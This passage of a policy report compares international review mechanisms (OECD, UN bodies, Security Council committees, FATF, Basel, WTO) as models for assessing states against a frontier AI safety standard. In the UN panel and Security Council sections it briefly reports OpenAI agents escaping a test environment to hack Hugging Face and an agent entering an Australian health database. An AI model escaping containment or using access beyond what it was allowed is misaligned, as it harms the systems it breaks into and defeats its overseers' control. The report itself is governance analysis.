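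Finding assessors would be difficult. The Forum requires public officials with practical experience, which for AI mostly means staff of the security institutes. A might object to a British assessor because Britain's institute depends on A's developer for access to models. The objection would have some force, since an assessor whose institute will need access to the next model has a reason not to offend the developer. Assessors from Singapore and Kenya, which both belong to the institutes' network, would have less at stake but may have less experience of testing the largest models.

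The questionnaire to other members would help assessors more with incidents than with tests. Dozens of countries could report whether A's regulator had warned them about a dangerous fault and answered their questions. They could not judge the tests unless A shared the results, so the assessors would still need to read A's files. The OECD's experience with protecting tax secrets would be useful for handling those files, but details of how a model helps to make a weapon are more dangerous than tax information.

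If A refused to join, the Forum could treat it as a relevant non-member. Assessors could review A's published laws from abroad, as tax assessors did when the pandemic stopped travel, and collect evidence from countries that use A's models. They could establish that A has no testing law, but not how well its testers work. A would probably ignore the report, but buyers and regulators in other countries might take it into account.

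The full review would also be slow. The tax Forum has moved to lighter monitoring of each country every two years, with a detailed review if something seems to have gone wrong. It can also study one problem across many countries at once. An AI forum could do the same after a serious incident, for example by asking every member how its regulator learned of it and how long that took.

Country B, with few incidents so far, could begin with a review of its law alone. The assessors would check whether the law required B's hospitals, banks and ministries to report serious incidents and let a named office demand records from suppliers. B could get training before the second phase, when the assessors would look at the log.

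B would also fill in the questionnaire about A. If B had sent A's regulator four reports of the same fault in a hospital system and received one reply, the assessors would learn this from B's answers, and A would have to explain itself to a group in which B had an equal say.

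## United Nations bodies

The United Nations already has 193 members, including the United States and China, whereas the OECD had to persuade countries to join its tax forum. The Security Council can impose duties on all UN members. So far, though, most of the UN's work on AI has taken place in the General Assembly, which gives every state a vote but can only make recommendations to governments.

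### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. The United States and China each have two, and the co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

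In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members of the artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States had demanded the recorded vote, and only Paraguay joined it in voting against. The American delegate called the panel and the yearly meeting a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

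The panel summarises existing research on non-military AI. It publishes one report a year and can add briefs on subjects it chooses, but it must not prescribe policy. It may name countries, and its first report does so when describing where the world's computing power is. A later brief could compare published studies of California's incident-reporting law with studies of the EU's rules. But the resolution does not let the panel demand a regulator's files, send a team to a country or grade a government.

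The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, makes a good case for somebody doing that job. It found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance tool, from binding laws to company promises, and found that few come with any measure of whether they work. The panel plans a brief on this problem, which would help whoever drafts a standard for states.

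The panel has a smaller role than some press coverage suggests. It has not released "its own set of principles and standards", although CEPA wrote that it had. Its report describes AI's capabilities and effects, and the gaps in the evidence. The report mentions technical standards as one of several tools for governments and suggests that the UN could help coordinate safety standards for open models, but it contains none. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs also declined to make recommendations, on the grounds that this would politicise the evidence.

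The panel can work much faster than an FSAP. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. By late September, the panel had published a brief on AI agents that described the incident, though the panel has no power to investigate such an incident itself.

In its July report, the panel offered to take on new tasks if member states set them, so the Assembly could in theory ask it to assess countries. This would probably be a mistake. Most panel members have other jobs, and if the panel graded governments, they would have a strong reason to fight over who sits on it. Ukraine already abstained in the February vote because it believed the Russian member was too close to state institutions, including a bank.

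### Two days in Geneva

The yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance was first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

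- AI is promising for development but has wide-ranging effects on society.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Hardly any government would object to this list, and it does not mention testing frontier models or reporting incidents. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that the summary also carries little political weight because governments did not negotiate it. Delegations in Geneva could describe their own rules and criticise those of others, but no delegation had to respond to criticism.

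The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Any assessment scheme in the Assembly would need those governments' votes. Many would presumably want help with computing power and training in return for letting assessors in, and giving them some would be reasonable.

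The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also hold talks between governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. The Assembly may use that review to decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

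These talks are the Assembly's best opportunity to endorse the idea of a frontier AI standard. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants something similar, but he leaves office at the end of December. On 24 November 2026 he called for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods of evaluating and verifying risks, and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

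The mood among governments had also worsened. That same week, an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft that affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss AI for development. Only 79 states voted for it, with 57 against and more than 40 abstaining. The vote was partly about procedure and Russia, so it understates support for the UN's work. The EU, which backs the scientific panel, complained that the draft would influence the Compact review before the real discussions had begun. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue. Still, it would be hard to pass a text about inspecting governments in an Assembly this divided over one about holding discussions.

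### The Assembly already has a way to review every state

The General Assembly could create country reviews for AI without amending the UN Charter, as it did for human rights. In 2006 it set up the Human Rights Council and told it to review the human rights record of every UN member. This process, called the Universal Periodic Review, covers each country about every four and a half years.

In the UN Human Rights Council's Universal Periodic Review, the government under review writes a report on itself. UN staff add a compilation of UN bodies' findings and a summary of submissions from campaigners and other outsiders. Delegates from other states then question the government for a few hours and make recommendations. The government chooses which recommendations to accept, and it receives no grade.

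An AI version of the UN's human rights review would be a peer review covering nearly every country. Outside submissions would be valuable because a whistleblower's group or a hospital association could give other governments evidence that the reviewed country's ministry had left out. But diplomats would run the session, few of them could judge a safety evaluation, and friendly states tend to use their speaking time for praise. Powerful states can also decline to attend. Every UN member took part in the first round of human rights reviews, but the United States did not attend its own review in November 2025, and the other members could do little except express regret and reschedule.

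### The digital office and UNDP

Guterres's small Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat with people from the ITU and UNESCO. It does not direct the panel's scientific work and has no mandate to assess countries. The resolution requires the Secretary-General to support both new bodies within existing resources, so the office would need new money to hire evaluators of frontier models.

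Another part of the Secretariat, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, does compare countries. Every two years it ranks all 193 members by how well they provide government services online. Volunteers who know the local language test each country's official websites, which requires no invitation from the government, and the department combines their findings with data on telecoms and education. A similar survey for AI standards could check whether a country has published a testing law and whether a hospital can find the form for reporting an incident. It would be cheap and would include the United States and China even without their consent, but it could only cover what the public can see.

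UNDP, the UN's development agency, works more closely with governments. It has offices for about 170 countries and territories, and carries out an AI study when a government wants one. Its teams read the country's policies, send out questionnaires, and interview officials, companies and academics. They examine the government's own use of AI, the conditions it creates for others to use AI, and ethics, and then recommend next steps.

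UNDP finished its first 26 studies quickly. Its local staff also stay in the country after the report comes out, which is an advantage over UNESCO, whose experts may never return. But UNDP helps governments carry out the projects its studies recommend, so, like the World Bank, it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. It also has no projects in the United States, where most frontier developers are.

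### How the Security Council checks national laws

The Security Council has 15 members. Five (the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain) are permanent and can veto its decisions, and the other ten serve two-year terms. Under the UN Charter, all member states must carry out the Council's decisions. The Council has mostly used this power in particular crises, but twice in the early 2000s it ordered every country to pass certain kinds of laws.

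After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Security Council resolution 1373 required all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and tighten their borders. In 2004, resolution 1540 required them to stop terrorists and other non-state groups from getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each resolution has a committee of all 15 Council members, with its own experts to examine what states have done to comply.

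| | Resolution 1373, on terrorism | Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines countries | A directorate with a few dozen staff | A group of up to nine experts |
| Main record | A detailed survey of the country's laws and practice, which staff update and discuss with the government | A matrix with several hundred boxes, which experts fill in from the government's reports and published laws |
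| Visits | To more than 100 countries, with their consent | Far fewer, by invitation |
| What outsiders can see | Regional and global summaries, and a country's report if it agrees | The country's matrix, if it agrees |

The visits under resolution 1373 come closest to a real assessment. The directorate's staff spend several days in the country, usually with specialists from bodies such as Interpol. They meet prosecutors, police, customs officers and the office that tracks suspicious payments, and may visit an airport or a border post. They can therefore find out, for example, that a country has a good law on freezing assets but has never used it. They then send the government a report with recommendations and later ask what it has done about them.

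The 1540 experts work mainly at their desks. For each duty, such as punishing anyone who makes a biological weapon, they look for a law and a penalty and record them in the matrix. The government can correct the entry. This gives the committee a record for all 193 states, including the handful that have never sent it a report. But a full row shows that laws exist and gives very little evidence of whether anyone enforces them. The committee cautions that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance.

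The great strength of both systems is their coverage. Every UN member submitted at least one report on terrorism within a few years of resolution 1373, and more than 180 have reported on weapons. Many states sent later reports much more slowly, often because the same few officials had to answer questionnaires from several committees. Small states with no weapons programme also wondered why they should spend scarce time on the subject. Country B, which only uses frontier models, might feel the same about model testing.

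Resolution 1373's failure to define terrorism did more serious harm, because some governments used the duty to fight terrorism as a pretext for laws against journalists and opponents. UN human rights experts have criticised this for years. An AI resolution that left "serious incident" undefined would carry a similar risk, since a government could classify a chatbot's insult to the president as one.

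Neither committee punishes a state for weak laws. The Council can impose sanctions separately, but it has not used them to make an ordinary government improve its export controls. Agreement on the subject has also become harder to reach. In September 2026 the Council met to mark 25 years since the 9/11 attacks, and was due to adopt its first formal statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the talks were tense, partly over the wording on new technology.

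### Borrowing a club's rules

The Council has also called on states to follow a standard that another body wrote. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, had 33 members in 2005, two of them regional organisations. That July, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1617, in which it "strongly urges" all UN member states to implement the FATF's recommendations. It repeated the call in 2019, after the FATF had rewritten the recommendations.

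Resolution 1373 requires states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, but the Security Council only urges them to follow the FATF's detailed rules on how to do so. This let the FATF keep revising its rules without a new Council vote each time. The Council also did not have to create an inspectorate, because the FATF, its regional partners, the IMF and the World Bank were already assessing countries. The Council's counter-terrorism staff use the results of these assessments in their own work.

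It is hard to tell how much the Council's support added. The FATF had begun naming uncooperative countries in 2000, and banks paid attention to its lists without help from the UN. The resolution probably did more for the rules' legitimacy than for their enforcement. A finance minister in a country outside the FATF could tell parliament that the UN wanted the new law, which is easier to defend than a demand from the G7.

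China was only an FATF observer when it voted for Security Council resolution 1617, and became a member in 2007. This is an encouraging precedent for frontier AI, because a permanent member supported rules it had not written. But China was already on its way to joining FATF. China does not belong to the AI security institutes' network, and would be unlikely to vote for a standard from a group with no plans to admit it.

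### What an AI resolution would need

A Security Council resolution passes with nine votes if no permanent member votes against it. Abstentions do not count as vetoes, so a resolution on frontier AI could pass even if the United States and China abstained.

American objections are firm. At a Council briefing on frontier AI risk on 23 September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the United States took a similar line in a Council debate a year earlier. Washington is more open to cooperation on security. In June 2026 a senior State Department official, Jacob Helberg, saw "potential benefits" in working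 with other countries on some threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But he was talking about allies, and China could also veto Council action.

China's government speaks much more warmly of the UN. At the February vote, it asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. It has also raised safety. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a meeting China hosted in July, calls for AI to remain under human control and for leading companies to add guardrails to their models. These statements don't commit China to letting foreigners read its regulators' files. China is also building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had agreed to establish by July, so it has another forum for its ideas.

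The two earlier resolutions passed unanimously because they were aimed at terrorists, whom every permanent member wanted to stop. The permanent members also had many of the required laws already, and in 2011 the United States invited the 1540 committee to make its first country visit there. A duty to test frontier models, however, would fall first on the United States and China, and at present neither would welcome it.

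A narrower resolution would therefore have a better chance. The Council could require states to prevent terrorists from using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and let each government decide how. Resolution 1540 may already cover some of this, because its controls on "related materials" include technology that could be used to design such weapons, provided the technology is covered by a treaty or a national control list. If a government put a dangerous model on its list, the 1540 experts would have grounds to ask how it keeps that model from terrorists. Adding AI to the matrix for all states would be harder, because the committee works by consensus and any of its 15 members could block the change.

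Open-weight models would be the main obstacle to agreement. A state cannot recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a serious duty would have to apply before release. That would be a heavy burden on China, whose developers publish many of the strongest open models. China might insist on softer wording or ask for equally strict rules on closed American models. The text would also not cover the risk of a model causing harm without a terrorist's involvement.

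Incident reporting looks more promising. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents. If it holds, the two governments might let the Council ask other states to share warnings in a similar way. Countries that only use AI would gain from this. Australia's prime minister, for example, disclosed on the day of the September briefing that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

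The Council can also begin without a resolution. No member has a veto over procedural matters such as holding a meeting, and France used its month as Council president to organise the September briefing. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* argues that an earlier Council statement left members room to monitor AI's effects on security without settling who should govern AI. Regular briefings could give the Council an agreed account of what had gone wrong, which it would need before acting, though they would not be assessments.

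### The test case in the Council and the Assembly

Suppose the Council overcame these obstacles, ordered every state to require independent testing of frontier models before release and the reporting of serious incidents, and set up a committee like the one for resolution 1540. Country A's developer submits all its models for testing, but no law requires it to. Country A would be breaking a binding obligation, which is more serious than the rating of "materially noncompliant" it would get on the banking scale.

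The consequences might be smaller. A's matrix would have an empty box for the testing law but full ones for its skilled testers, budget and agreements with allies. A could keep the matrix off the committee's website. If A were a permanent member, its diplomat would sit on the committee, and A could veto any attempt to punish it. A could also refuse a visit, and then nobody from the UN would see the test files.

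The resolution would affect Country B more. B would have to write an incident law and report on it, perhaps using a model law from another small state. The committee could pass B's request for help to governments and agencies willing to pay, as the 1540 committee does. A visit like those under resolution 1373 would also help, because the team could follow one incident from the hospital where it happened to the cyber agency's log. But B would have had no say in the resolution unless it was on the Council that year, and its officials might reasonably ask why they had a deadline while A had an empty box.

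Under the Assembly's present arrangements, neither country would get an assessment. The scientific panel could discuss A's testing system in a brief if researchers had published something about it. In New York, A's minister could present voluntary testing as good practice, and B's could describe the faults its hospitals had found, but the co-chairs probably wouldn't name either country in their summary.

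If the Assembly set up reviews like those for human rights, B could publicly ask A why it had no testing law and what it had done with B's incident reports. A might reply that its developer already cooperates and accept a recommendation to "consider" legislation, and its next review would be four and a half years later. Or A might not attend. B's own review would work better if its doctors submitted evidence, because other governments could then ask B's minister about hospital failures missing from the official report.

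## Whether states would accept assessment against standards written by a few

A country that uses frontier models but doesn't develop them could fairly ask why anyone should grade it against rules that other governments wrote. The same question has never been fully settled in finance, but many countries let the IMF's assessors in because they wanted loans, advice or foreign investors. An AI assessor would have less to offer, so the governments that wrote the standards would have to rely more on persuasion.

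### Why a few states might write the rules

The first argument for letting a small club of governments write the standards is that few governments have the expertise. The UN's scientific panel found that most countries cannot assess frontier models, and a government that has never tested one will struggle to say how much time or access a tester needs. But much of the expertise belongs to the developers, so even a club of expert governments would depend on the companies it wants to regulate. The shortage of experts is a good reason to let experts write the draft, but not a reason to let only their governments approve it.

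Another argument for letting a few states write the standards is speed, because developers can release several generations of models while 190 governments argue over a definition. But small groups can also be slow when their members disagree about money. The Basel Committee did not finish its response to the 2008 financial crisis until December 2017, after a long dispute between European and American regulators. A group that included both the United States and China might take even longer, and one that left out either would be faster only because it had avoided the hardest negotiation.

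The risks also cross borders. *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (Gundani, 2025) reports that Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, warned in 2025 that no state can contain them alone. If a failure in one country can harm hospitals in all the others, every country has a reason to want the rest assessed and a reason to care what the standard requires. Cross-border risk therefore supports wide authorship as much as wide assessment, and only expertise and speed favour having a small group write the standard.

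Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, favours a comparison with the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles through the G20 and then put them into practice at home. He told the UN in September 2026 that this was "the kind of approach we need now" (Koopman 2026, *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*). The comparison also supports states that object to standards written by a few. In 2009 the Basel Committee grew from 13 countries to 27 jurisdictions, with new members including Brazil, China and India. The new members had lived with the Committee's rules for years, but got seats only after a crisis that began in the banks of the countries that had written the rules.

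### What the other states could object to

At the UN's Geneva meeting in July 2026, the Group of 77 (2026), which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, said in a joint statement with China that the rules for AI would fail if only the countries most advanced in the technology shaped them. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries set up, calls for an equal voice in shaping standards.

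How much it matters that only a few countries wrote the standards depends on what happens after a bad grade. Campaign groups often grade governments without asking permission, and governments can ignore them. But if a country loses a loan, a market or access to new models because of a bad grade, the standard works much like a law, and it becomes hard to justify giving that country no say in it. A club that wants its grades to have consequences therefore has more need to let other countries help draft the standards.

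An AI club could give seats to affected states. The Financial Stability Board has a weak version of this. Since 2011 its members have met authorities from about 70 other jurisdictions in six regional groups, where those authorities can comment on the Board's work but do not vote on its decisions. An AI club could go further and reserve, say, a third of its votes for countries without a frontier AI developer.

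Giving more countries seats may achieve little by itself. In *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, Spiniello (2026) asks how the African Union can influence AI rules when participation is "formally broad" but a few still control the infrastructure, agendas and concepts. A delegate who arrives after the existing members have defined "frontier model" and "serious incident" can only adjust the details. New members would need to take part before the first draft is written, and somebody would have to pay for their experts.

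Another worry is that those who write the standards will protect their own companies or governments. Under the Basel Committee's first capital rules for banks, from 1988, for example, a bank lending $100 million in dollars to Singapore's government needed $8 million of capital behind the loan. The same loan to Turkey's government required none, because Turkey belonged to the OECD and Singapore did not. All the states that wrote the rule were OECD members. The Committee did not agree on a replacement until 2004.

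An AI standard offers similar temptations. American authors could put heavy duties on open-weight models, which many Chinese developers publish, and Chinese authors could exempt them. Both might prefer to leave out the models that companies use internally. Jack Clark of Anthropic said yes when asked in October whether he would favour regulation from the countries that produce AI, AsiaOne reported. He may think those countries understand the technology best, but a developer would also find its own government easier to lobby than a hundred foreign ones.

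A review clause would help if the standard lapsed after two years unless members renewed it, and if outsiders could propose amendments. Basel took sixteen years to replace its OECD rule, which would be far too long for AI. But the clause would do little if only the original authors could vote at the review.

The club could also assess the states that wrote the standards first. The Basel Committee did roughly this in 2012, when it began checking its members' rules, starting with the European Union, Japan and the United States. Two years later it graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, but the EU kept the exemption behind its lowest mark. Going first would expose states that break their own rules and let them find faults in the method before it is used on others. It would not expose a rule they had written to suit themselves, since they would pass, and only outsiders with votes can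 do much about such a rule.

The remaining objection is that country B would have to pay officials to collect reports of faults in country A's models. Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, made a related complaint at the UN in September. According to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), he said the Global South "cannot simply become a destination for data centres" while others make the decisions, and that developing countries should not bear the burden on water, energy and land while most of the profits go elsewhere.

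The best reply is to scale each country's duties to what it hosts. A country with a frontier developer would take on all of them. One with large computing sites would have to know who trains models there and whether thieves could copy those models. A country with neither would need only a small office to handle incident reports and foreign test results, and its hospitals would benefit.

Scaling would not entirely satisfy Malaysia, whose data centres would leave it with more duties than B, possibly on behalf of foreign companies. The fair solution would be to charge the companies that rent the computers, or their home governments. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, is a good precedent for making richer states pay. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. In 1990 governments added a fund to help with those countries' costs, and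 China and India joined the treaty within the next two years.

### When trade law treats a standard as international

Who wrote a standard can also matter in a trade dispute. Suppose country B bars its hospitals from using any model without proof of independent testing, and A complains that this is a disguised barrier against its developer. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base their product rules on "relevant international standards" where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. If B's rule followed such a standard for a legitimate aim such as safety, the WTO would presume that it was not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and A would have to prove otherwise.

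An international standard can protect a weaker country from a stronger one. The EU once allowed only a European species of fish to be sold as sardines. Peru, which exported a Pacific species, challenged the rule and won in 2002, relying on an international food standard that permitted the name with a suitable label.

The agreement describes an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The WTO's Appellate Body, its highest court, applied this test in 2012 in a dispute between Mexico and the United States over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Mexico relied on a standard from a regional dolphin-protection agreement, which new countries could join only if the existing members agreed to invite them. The judges decided that this was not open enough, so the standard did not count as international.

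A text by five states would fail for the same reason if those states chose who could join. A body with five members could meet the membership test if any WTO member could join automatically, but other countries would also have to recognise its work on standards. The judges drew on a WTO committee decision from 2000, which lists six principles for making international standards.

| Principle | What it involves | A text written by five states | The same text after adoption by an open body |
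|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publishing plans and drafts, with time for comments | Possible, if the five choose to publish | Normally met |
| Openness | Letting all WTO members' relevant bodies take part at every stage | Not met if membership is by invitation | Met for the final stages, but doubtful for the drafting |
| Impartiality and consensus | Considering all views and favouring no supplier or country | Hard to show | Better, if members can still change the text |
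| Effectiveness and relevance | Meeting real regulatory needs and keeping up with science | Probably the club's best point | At risk if approval takes years |
| Coherence | Avoiding overlap with other international bodies | Depends on cooperation with them | Easier |
| Development dimension | Helping developing countries take part | Weak without funding | Still weak without funding |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is an open body, and it can put a finished text from outside to a vote of its national members. In 2008 ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards used this route to approve Microsoft's file format for Office documents, which an industry association had prepared. The national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed and lost. A club could do the same with its AI standard, which would greatly improve the standard's legal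 position. But an opponent could still argue that a late vote does not make up for closed drafting, and countries that had lost the vote would hardly feel that they had helped write the standard.

However, the agreement covers goods, while most customers use frontier models as an online service. The WTO's separate agreement on services also defines international organisations by open membership but gives their standards less weight. The test-case standard sets out what governments should do, so it may not count as a product standard. Trade law would more easily recognise the technical documents behind it, such as test methods or a reporting format. Banking mostly avoided these difficulties because the services agreement has an exception for measures that protect the financial system. AI has no exception of its own, although governments could invoke national security.

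Trade law would matter more if the club punished countries for poor assessments. A dispute over shrimp imports suggests how the WTO might treat the import ban that Trager and colleagues propose. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as it did. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but found the ban discriminatory, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not with others. The United States then offered talks more widely, accepted programmes comparable to its own, and won in 2001.

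A club could therefore defend a ban without everyone's agreement, but only if it had negotiated properly with the countries affected. A losing government can still avoid enforcement by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which leaves the case unresolved because the body stopped functioning in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments.

### What governments have said

The United States objects to new oversight rather than to small groups. Before the G20 technology meeting in September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada leaned instead towards balancing innovation with safety and public trust. Three weeks later, President Trump told the UN that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said America would "encourage it, not rein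 it in".

Yet the United States has its own club, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories by June. In November the United States and nine other participants signed a declaration on coordinating sensitive technologies and infrastructure. The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily headlined its article on the pact *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Washington might find a safety standard from this group easier to accept than one from the UN, but Beijing would have strong reason to reject it.

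China says it prefers the UN. Its ambassador in Geneva said in July that the UN should be the main channel and that countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). That position appeals to countries that buy from both China and the United States. It would also suit China if the rules were made in a body where the United States has only one of 193 votes.

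*Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham wants a single set of global standards and has presented Britain as an "honest broker". That role will be difficult, given the American reservations, Chinese ambitions, warnings from technology companies and disagreements inside Burnham's own government described in Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis from early December. Britain's first task at the G20 would be to win agreement on technical standards for developing advanced AI. Even if it succeeded, most of the countries facing assessment would have had no seat of their own in the negotiations.

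Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said in October that the countries with the biggest AI sectors, including the United States, China and India, should take part in setting guardrails, along with those in the AI supply chain. That would presumably include countries that make chips and chip-making equipment, such as South Korea and the Netherlands. These countries have useful knowledge and some leverage, because developers depend on their products. But country B, which only buys the finished service, would still be left out.

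India has supported several approaches. Prokerala's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said in Geneva that the talks belonged at the UN and that the Global South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" to participate meaningfully. In September, Foreign Minister S. Jaishankar defended every nation's right to build its own models. Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that India joined the American-led declaration in November. These positions are easy enough to reconcile, since a government can demand a universal forum and still join a small one when invited.

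The African Union has had a seat at the G20 since 2023. The Union's deputy chair, Selma Malika Haddadi, said in September 2025 that this made Africa responsible for "co-authoring outcomes" (Haddadi, in *Keynote Statement*). In April 2026 the Union's Peace and Security Council called for global frameworks to be inclusive and representative, and asked officials to finish a common African position on AI (African Union, *Communiqué*, 2026). Until that position exists, it is hard to know what African governments would demand from a frontier standard.

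These developing-country statements neither request country assessment nor reject it outright. The Group of 77 insists on respect for sovereignty and "policy space", meaning a country's freedom to choose its own policies. The South Centre wants "interoperability, not uniformity", which seems to reject Burnham's single set of standards. The two positions would be closer if the standard required results, such as a complete incident log, and let each country decide which office keeps the log. The South Centre also wants "auditable outcomes" and help for developing countries to test AI systems themselves.

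### If Washington or Beijing refused

If the United States alone refused assessment, the assessors could examine countries with at most a quarter of the world's leading AI supercomputing power, according to the UN panel's figures. If China also refused, that share would fall to a tenth. Computing power is an imperfect measure of who develops the best models, but counting leading developers instead would show a similar gap.

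If either the United States or China refused to be assessed, the other would be more likely to refuse. American politicians would object to opening a regulator's files on American developers while the files on Chinese developers stayed closed, and Chinese officials would object to the reverse. The two governments would probably have to agree to be assessed at the same time, by teams that neither controlled.

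The United States did not complete its first review under the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) until 2010, about a decade after the programme began, and China followed in 2011. By then the 2008 crisis had spread from American mortgages to banks around the world. The delay arguably gave the IMF time to test its method, but the IMF spent that decade assessing other countries while the largest risk built up in the United States.

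In AI, the countries that accepted assessment would soon see that it was unfair, and some would probably leave. British and French developers would complain that their regulators were putting them at a disadvantage. Country B would get a poor grade for a missing incident log, while Country A, which could prevent many of the incidents, would get no grade.

Treaties often deal with this problem by taking effect only once enough important states have joined. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least 11 countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by all 44 states it names, and it has never entered into force because the United States, China and several others have not ratified it. A two-thirds rule based on computing power would also give the United States a veto, since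 it has three-quarters of the world's computing power.

It would be better to start the two halves of the test-case standard separately. Countries could begin reporting incidents at once, since the reports help those who collect them even if A stays out. The duty to test would apply to each host country as it joined. Until A joined, assessors should not mark B down for lacking reliable evidence about A's models, because B cannot make A provide it.

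## Dividing the work among several bodies, or creating a new one

Governments could have different existing bodies write the standards, test models, assess countries and impose penalties, much as they divide the work on money laundering. Or they could create a new organisation, as they did for aviation and shipping in the 1940s. Dividing the work could start without a new treaty, since each body would stay roughly within its present mandate. A new organisation would be designed for AI, but negotiating it would probably take a long time.

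### How governments share the work on money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets the rules in 40 recommendations on matters such as checking bank customers and seizing criminals' money. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies bring in most other countries, for a total of more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026). The FATF assesses its own members, the regional bodies assess theirs, and the IMF or the World Bank occasionally leads an evaluation. They all use the same method, so a grade should mean the same thing whichever body does the assessment.

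Three reports that the FATF adopted in February 2026 show how different bodies share the work of evaluating countries. The IMF led the evaluation of Austria, the FATF evaluated Italy, and the FATF and its Asia-Pacific partner evaluated Singapore together.

The team assessing Austria was in the country from 16 June to 2 July 2025, according to *Austria* (2026), the IMF's own edition of the report. The team graded both Austria's laws and their results. On the law, Austria was compliant or largely compliant with 39 of the 40 recommendations and partially compliant with one. Its grades were much worse on the 11 outcomes that a good system should achieve. The FATF's *Austria's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) lists one outcome as high, two as substantial and eight as moderate, a grade that means a country needs major improvements. For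 example, the office that analyses suspicious payments was short of staff, and narrow readings of the money-laundering offence kept the number of cases low. Austria has three years to complete a list of reforms.

Frontier AI assessments need this double grade because a country's laws can be better or worse than its practice. Austria has good laws but middling results. In the test case, Country A has no law requiring testing, but its developer volunteers every model for it. A single grade for Country A would hide either the missing law or the good testing.

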